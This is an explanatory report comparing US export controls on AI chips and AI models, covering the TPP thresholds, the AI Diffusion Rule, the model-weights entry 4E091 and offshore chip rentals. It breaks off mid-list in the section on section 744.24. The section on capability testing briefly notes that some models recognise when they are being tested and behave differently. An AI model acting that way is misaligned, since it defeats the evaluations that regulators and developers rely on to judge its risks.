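# Export Controls on AI Chips and AI Models Compared

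## What export controls are, and how AI came under them

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send or reveal to foreigners. Governments apply them mainly to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern these items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. If a control covers a sale, the exporter needs a BIS license before exporting the item.

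Since October 2022, BIS has used these rules to limit which foreign buyers can get the advanced chips that train and run AI models. The Commerce Department first applied export controls to AI models in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest systems. Controlling models is very different from controlling chips, because a chip is physically shipped to its buyer, while a customer abroad can use a model and receive only its answers.

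### Four questions

According to an archived set of questions and answers from BIS, whether a shipment needs an export license depends on four facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and what they will use it for. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* adds a fifth, what else the parties do, which is meant to cover people who finance or forward goods for weapons projects.

The exporter looks up the item in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. Exporters classify their own products and are responsible for any mistakes, though they can ask BIS for a ruling. Items within BIS's jurisdiction that have no specific entry are classified as EAR99.

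The exporter next checks the destination. Each entry on the list carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a table called the Country Chart cross-references those reasons with countries. An X where the two meet means the exporter needs a license, unless one of the standing exceptions applies. A few entries and a few embargoed countries have separate rules outside the chart.

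Prohibitions on dangerous users and uses apply to everything subject to the EAR, including items that aren't on the control list. Office printers, for example, may not need a license for most of the world but still need one if the buyer is under a BIS denial order or the printers are going to a missile program. So BIS can still restrict an item that has been removed from the list, based on who receives it. This is relevant to AI models, which were on the list for less than two years.

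### The law behind the questions

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018. Earlier export control statutes lapsed unless Congress renewed them, but ECRA has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. ECRA's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), are broad. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes any information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An "export" includes sending an item out of the country in any manner. The President can also control an "in-country transfer", such as a company in Shenzhen reselling an American server to another buyer in the city.

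An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who holds an Indian passport and a temporary work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. Under BIS's *Release*, a conversation can count as a release, and so can letting someone see an item if that reveals the technology. The definition in BIS's *Export* (2016) excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, which people cannot easily read. Model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, are about as unreadable, but BIS classified them as technology when it added them to the list in 2025 as 4E091,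 where the E marks the technology group.

The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some goods made abroad. Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the leading AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan to make them, so a chip could go straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States. The rule brings such a chip under the EAR if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. The version for advanced computing applies to every destination, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

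BIS normally imposes a license requirement by publishing a rule. ECRA also lets it send a single company an "is-informed letter", which notifies the company that it needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually accompanies rulemaking. BIS used such letters to block chip sales to China before anyone considered using one for a model. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered an is-informed letter the most likely basis for the June order against Anthropic, though the government had not published its legal reasoning.

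### From the first chip rule to the remote-access rule

AI came under these controls in six steps.

- October 2022: BIS imposed controls on advanced computing chips and on certain supercomputer and chipmaking uses, which it later summarized in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- October 2023: BIS revised the rule and, from November 17, required a license for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself was, as it confirmed in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
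- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of certain unpublished models.
- May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told enforcement officials to leave the rule alone, a decision it made public in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
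- June 2026: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- November 2026: With BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency extended chip licensing to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

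(In the November text BIS writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI". An executive order changed the term; the chips are the same.)

Chip exporters have four years of published rules to work from, though BIS has rewritten them often. For models, there has been only one rule, which BIS never enforced, and one order, which arrived by private letter. The November rule also deleted entry 4E091, so the control list again has no entry written for model weights. The policy strategist Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that one-off enforcement decisions become precedents, and that enough of them can amount to a framework before anyone has designed one. With only one order so far, that is still a prediction, but nothing in ECRA prevents it, since the statute provides for notice to individual companies.

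### Chips, data centers and models as things to control

A chip is easier to control than an AI model. It is a physical object in one place at a time, an official can count it and look up its performance, and a seller who hands it over no longer has it. Diversion, the trade's term for passing a chip on to a forbidden user, requires someone to physically move it.

A data center is a building full of such chips, which customers can use from elsewhere by logging in over a network. This remote access separates possessing the hardware from benefiting from it, which the early chip rules could treat as the same thing. A firm in Shenzhen could train a model on chips in Malaysia that it never owned or imported. BIS still applies its controls to the hardware. Under the November 2026 rule, the chips require a license because of the customers that the data center serves.

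Model weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone who has them, knows the model's architecture and has enough computing power can run a private copy. Transferring weights resembles a classic export because a definite thing passes from one party to another, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for the existing legal authorities. But the sender keeps the original, the recipient can make many more copies, and customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect.

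With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests through a chat window or an API, a connection that lets one company's software call another's. Most users of the leading American models use them this way. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that users abroad then gain access to a capability, while possession of the technology stays in the United States. The EAR have long covered software that people download or copy, but a continuous service fits them less easily because no moment in it resembles a delivery.

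An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. According to Reddie, these models escape control because nobody can contain a file once it has spread around the world. The law also generally places publicly available software and technology outside the EAR altogether, so an exporter of published weights doesn't need to consult the control list. This exclusion is a policy choice, and it has exceptions. Some encryption software and certain files for producing firearms remain subject to the EAR even after publication. The AI Diffusion Rule made no such exception for AI and covered only closed weights.

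Because of these differences, the law may treat the same model weights in three ways, depending on what the developer does with them. Sending them privately to a foreign firm is an export. Posting them on a public website probably puts them outside the EAR. If the developer keeps them in the country and sells the model's answers, lawyers disagree about whether it has exported anything. This is odd from a security point of view, because publication is the least controlled of the three even though it gives away the most.

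### One buyer, two purchases

Suppose a software company in Shenzhen wants to buy a server with eight advanced American AI chips. The server is easy to classify because the chips' specifications are published, the control list sets numerical thresholds, and computers built around such chips have their own entry, 4A090. The destination is also clear. China is one of the countries under a US arms embargo, and exporting these chips to those countries requires a license. Delivery to the company's branch in Dubai would require one too, because since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered.

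Finding out who receives the server takes more work. The seller can check the recipient's name, address and bank against the government's lists and look for a parent company. A front company can defeat such a check, but there is still a definite answer that an investigator could find.

The last thing to check is the use, which can change without anyone outside the building seeing it. The company may truthfully write in its application that the server will translate product reviews, then use it for military work a month later. BIS deals with this partly through conditions on the license. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. They include the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor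 Chips* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. One of the rule's conditions is that the buyer run rigorous know-your-customer checks, which verify who its own customers are, so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely. The seller therefore depends on the buyer to prevent misuse that the seller cannot observe.

Suppose the same company buys two hundred subscriptions to a hosted model that runs in Virginia. Whether it has received an export depends on what counts as the item. If the item is the model's weights, the company has received no export, because the weights have not moved. If it is the model's answers, a few might qualify as controlled technology, such as instructions necessary to develop a controlled cyberweapon, but a translated product review would not. If it is access to the running model, the government's authority is less certain. Rozenshtein points out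 that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over a network, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to such use.

The destination depends on what counts as the export, because the model's answers go to Shenzhen while its weights stay on the server. The customer's users may also be somewhere other than its address. One employee may log in from Toronto. Another may be a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa in the company's California office. If access counts as technology, serving that employee is a deemed export to China, even though the user and the server are both in the United States.

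The provider knows who pays for the subscriptions, but it is much less likely to know who is using them or what nationality they are. In June, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The last question is what the buyer will do with the purchase, and a model provider is better placed to answer it than a chip seller. The seller cannot see how a server is used after it ships. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect it, refuse it or close the account. But intent is harder to judge than text, because an engineer who wants to fix a flaw in a piece of code and an intruder who wants to exploit it would send much the same request to find it.

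## Which chips and which models are covered

BIS decides whether an AI chip needs a license mainly by how fast it calculates. The United States sorted computers by speed long before AI, and it has changed the formula as hardware improved. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new formula. When BIS wrote an entry for AI models in 2025, it also used a count of operations, in this case the number used to train a model. That count is a much less reliable measure of what a model can do than speed is of what a chip can do.

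### How BIS measures a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) combines the number of operations a chip can perform each second with the length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the current version in its October 2023 rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and running a neural network consists largely of these operations. Chipmakers count each one as two operations, which is why there is a 2 in the formula. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts, though the results are usually about equal because a chip can typically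 process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones.

The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors. BIS introduced the measure in 2023 because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips, each below the TPP threshold, into a machine as powerful as one built from large chips.

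These are the thresholds in force:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The die measures 814 square millimeters, so the performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the threshold for 3A090.a. (Nvidia's datasheet also gives a rate twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. BIS counts the rate without that shortcut.)

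The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die is as large as the H100's, which gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. With the same performance, a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have pushed the density above 3.2 and put the chip under 3A090.b. To stay off the list, Nvidia had to use a full-size die in a chip with about 15 percent of the H100's computing performance.

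Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both entries unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China. Some products with AI chips were already covered by other entries on the control list, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to those entries so that the chip controls apply to these products too.

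### Chips designed to the line

Under the first version of the test, in October 2022, exporting a chip to China required a license if the chip both reached what would now be a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The test included data speed because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to each other.

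Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400. The H800, an H100 with the same reduction, followed in 2023. Neither needed a license under the list, and both kept their full arithmetic speed for AI work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained its model on 2,048 H800s.

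In October 2023, BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion and based the test on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The new test covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then made the H20 to comply with the new limits.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | covered | covered |
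| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | not covered | covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | covered | covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | not covered | covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | not covered | not covered |

The H20 is poor for training but good for running a finished model. To produce each word or part of a word, a language model has to read its weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. TPP doesn't account for memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. The published thresholds did not change, and BIS later began to license H20 sales.

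Designing chips to fall just under a threshold is legal, and any published threshold encourages it because sellers can see how much performance to remove. The thresholds still had some effect, since the H800 kept nearly everything a customer wanted from an H100, while the H20 lost most of the computing power. The controls worked better once BIS measured the property it cared about, which it had only partly measured in 2022.

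### Memory and chipmaking equipment

China could also build its own AI chips, so BIS controls some of the parts and machines for making them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This memory is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The entry, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which every stack then in production exceeded. Memory inside a finished AI chip is classified with the chip, so the H20 could carry fast memory that a Chinese chip designer could not buy separately.

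The October 2022 rule covered equipment for making advanced chips, and the 2024 rule added more equipment. BIS called the equipment controls central to limiting China's production of advanced chips for its military. It also clarified how the controls apply to the software keys that unlock chipmaking and design tools.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

These controls let most countries receive the chips without a license. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) reports that BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where they needed no license. In response, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license for chips in 3A090.a to every destination, then relaxed the requirement for most destinations. The rule sorted buyers into three groups by the location of both the buyer and its headquarters,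 according to the policy database AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces most of the rule's text.

- Close allies: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland). Companies based there could receive chips without a license once they had certified that they would not pass them on to forbidden users.
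- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau. BIS would presume that it should deny an application.
- All other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. They could receive chips up to fixed allowances.

BIS set the allowances in TPP, which let it add up chips of different speeds. Dividing by the H100's TPP turns them into numbers of chips:

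| Allowance for the middle group | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One country that gave the US government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved data-center company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

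Chips for approved companies did not count toward the country's allowance. A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could apply for a single approval covering many countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the EAR for a rule about where a company must locate its computing power.

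*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, defended the three groups but criticized the chip limits. It pointed out that a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect 1,700 chips a year through each, and proposed lowering that limit to about 300. It also called for a higher ceiling for India, which was likely to use up 50,000 chips quickly, and argued that the allied group left out too many partners, including Israel and much of Eastern Europe.

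### ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights

The same rule created the first control-list entry for AI models. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. Sending such weights to any country required a license, and BIS would presume denial for any recipient headquartered outside the allied group. The rule was stricter on weights than on chips, since a company in India or Brazil had an allowance for chips but none for weights.

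The 50,000 H100s in one country's allowance could together train a model with 10^26 operations in about two months. This assumes that each chip runs at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, as is typical in large training runs, and so performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. BIS therefore also prohibited the data-center companies it approved from training such models outside the allied group without its permission.

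Companies headquartered in the allied group could move controlled weights without a license to any location outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they stored them securely. According to the text in AGORA, the storage conditions included:

- a high federal security standard for the data center, with an outside auditor's certificate every year;
- separate devices for the weights, which no other organization used;
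- limits on how much data could leave through each connection to the weights, with the tightest limits on any connection fast enough to copy them out within six months;
- background checks on staff, which excluded people who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

BIS gave companies a year to meet these conditions, until January 2026. By then it had already given up enforcing the rule.

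The entry also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. Because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, Gibson Dunn expected few unpublished models of that size to fall outside the entry, but doubted that foreign developers would know of the US claim of jurisdiction or accept it.

Published weights were exempt, whatever their size, and the rule's security conditions for data centers stated that they did not prevent intentional publication. The exemption also helped developers who kept their weights private. If a published model matched the abilities of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would rise accordingly. This made sense because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download one as good. A developer could work out whether the threshold had risen from "an average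 of widely used benchmarks" or ask BIS to confirm it, but the rule's classification procedure did not name the benchmarks. The threshold could not fall, however, so a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations never came under the entry.

The entry covered copying a model's files but not access to hosted models, which is the usual way of buying a model's services. The rule allowed approved data centers to offer this access through an API, and BIS said it would restrict it only if it put equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

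### Not enforced in 2025, removed in 2026

In May 2025, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule but did not repeal it, although many accounts say it did. The Commerce Department said in one version of its May 13 announcement that it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the announced policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrawn it in March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

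The delay caused confusion about chips. Exporters already needed a license to sell advanced chips to foreign branches of Chinese companies, and the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether they still needed the license. BIS said on May 31, 2026 that they did.

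The formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and replaced the worldwide license requirement with a list of countries. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a license for the three country groups that BIS treated as risky before 2025, which include China, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if their parent companies are American. BIS kept one of the rule's exceptions, which lets private manufacturers receive chips to develop, produce or store them.

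Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. It would have been a poor basis for the order, because those users sent requests to a hosted model and never received its weights.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

Gibson Dunn quotes BIS's reason for using training compute, which is that it is "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". There is a practical case for it. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, with the approximation

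training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model's parameters are its individual weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Calculating this figure doesn't require testing the model, and a developer can't easily hide a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Among models built in the same way at about the same time, those with more training compute tend to be more capable.

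The comparison fails over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Entry 4E091 existed for 22 months. At the central estimate, a developer at the end of that period could have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations at the start by using about 1.5 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Even at the slowest rate, a third of the original compute would have been enough.

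DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models on many benchmarks despite being trained with far less computation than the BIS threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The entry would have exempted it even above the threshold, because DeepSeek published the weights.

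Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger, stronger one, weakens the measure further. The smaller model acquires some of the larger one's abilities, but its training count doesn't include the operations used to train the larger model.

Developers can also use more computing power when a model is running, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In December 2024 the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model at two levels of computing power. The model solved 76 percent of the puzzles when it made 6 attempts at each, and 88 percent when it made 1,024. Its training compute was the same in both cases. This complicates export controls because a customer with enough chips can get better performance from a set of weights than the developer measured in its own tests.

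A model's general ability is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. A specialized model of proteins or genomes might help someone make a pathogen after relatively little training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump has since revoked the order.

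Researchers disagree about how to use compute thresholds. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts many of the same weaknesses but treats compute as a useful first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. The evidence fits the second view better if the filter only triggers an examination. A threshold would miss too much if it were the sole test for an export license.

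### Thresholds in Europe and California

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 also use training compute, but for different purposes.

| Law | Threshold | What follows | Who can adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (January 2025 to November 2026) | 10^26 operations or more, unpublished weights only | A license to transfer the weights | BIS; the threshold also rose with the best published model |
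| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Safety testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The European Commission, which can also designate smaller models |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Public reports on the model; a published safety framework if the developer earns over $500 million a year | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |

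Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the other two. In Europe, a model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on its abilities, its number of users and other evidence. Neither law exempts open-weight models above its threshold, whereas BIS exempted all open-weight models.

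A badly set threshold does less harm in these laws than in an export control. If the European threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork. If an export threshold covers one, the developer may lose a foreign sale. If an export threshold misses a dangerous model, the weights can leave the country and nobody can recall them.

### Testing what a model can do

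The alternative is to control models by what they can do. A capability test might measure whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Some developers already base their security on such tests. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

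That decision also shows why it is difficult to classify models by testing them. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts, given the model too few tools or stopped too early. Some models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic could act on an inconclusive result because its remedy was to add safeguards. An exporter needs a definite answer before shipping, because a wrong classification can make the shipment illegal.

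Chips seldom raise this problem. A chip's peak speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has and how fast they run, and both are fixed by the time it leaves the factory. The manufacturer prints this speed on a datasheet, which exporters must include when they notify BIS of certain chip sales to China. Buyers use the same figures to compare chips, so a seller who understated them would make its own product look worse. Independent laboratories can also check the figures, and BIS (2026) requires a third party in the United States to verify the specifications of the more powerful chips that the agency agreed in January 2026 to consider for export to China.

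BIS relies less on a chip's datasheet when it doesn't trust the designer. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip for an outside customer must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, which requires a license for China, unless it can show otherwise. According to the Federal Register, the factory could do so if BIS had approved the designer or the company that packages the chip, or if the designer met certain criteria. In November 2026 BIS narrowed those options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located. The presumption is still about a fact that an engineer could establish by examining the chip.

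There is no comparable way to calculate a model's abilities from its weights. The developer has to test the model on tasks, and the results apply only to that version, with the tools and computing budget used in the test. After release, a developer can change all three by training the model further, connecting it to a web browser or letting it reason for longer. Someone who holds the weights can also use a small amount of additional training to remove the safety training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

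The AI Diffusion Rule also used operation counts to regulate such changes. According to AGORA's text, approved data centers outside the allied group could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that allowed another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the amount the EU considers enough to make an entire model a systemic risk.

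A capability-based control would therefore need repeated tests. This is feasible for a hosted model, because the provider runs every copy and can test each new version before customers get it. But once a foreign company has the weights, it can modify them on its own computers, and neither BIS nor the original developer would know that the model needed testing again.

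## Renting controlled chips from abroad

A company barred from buying an advanced AI chip can sometimes rent one in another country. For the first four years of the chip controls, American export law barely restricted such rentals, because BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network is a service, not an export. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts these rentals without reversing that decision. It regulates the chips in the data center, so the same approach is difficult to apply to AI models.

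### Three letters about cloud computing

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about cloud computing, then a young business. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the EAR apply to the facts one company has described. It wrote that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality.

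A provider that sent its customers non-public software, or manuals and advice on using the system, could still be exporting those items. Americans also needed a license for any service they knew would directly help make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter of the data customers keep on its machines, so it needs no deemed export licenses for its foreign technicians who can see that data (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the burden of compliance fell on the cloud's users.

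The third letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), answered a company's question about an online store whose customers use a program on the seller's server and never download it. The agency found "no export of software", even if the users were foreign governments and the program was controlled encryption software. It added that there might still be an export of technology, but did not explain what that would be. Of the three opinions, this one covers the situation most like a hosted AI model, which customers also use without receiving a copy.

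Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, because sellers did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export. The firm also cautions that each opinion answered one set of facts, and that BIS never meant the opinions to be a complete set of rules.

### Chips for rent in Southeast Asia

The 2022 chip controls required a license to export advanced chips to China but not to Malaysia. A Malaysian firm could buy the chips, install them in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and rent them to a company in Hangzhou. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms that US export controls did not bar such remote access before November 2026. From November 2023, the Hangzhou company's own Malaysian branch needed a license to receive the same chips but could rent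 them without one.

Some foreign branches may also have bought chips during the year of confusion after BIS set aside the AI Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many were exported in that period. When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such sales needed a license, it let genuine data-center operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq.

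Most of what is known about the rentals comes from newspapers. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2025 the Journal reported that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai company.

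The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China itself, so the figure does not measure rentals.

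In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies in the region to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive items subject to the EAR. Tan reports that Malaysia's investment agency decided to advise data centers not to host, lease space to or serve these companies.

None of these reports gives a total for offshore rentals, and BIS could not have counted them from license applications because renting required no license. The host countries have large investments at stake. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports 123.5 billion ringgit of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 and warns that the new rule endangers projects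 that depend on Chinese demand.

### Section 744.24

BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

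The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Anyone who exports a covered chip, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within one, needs a license if two things are true:

- The chip is going to a data center, in any country, that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
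- The person making the transfer has "knowledge" of this.

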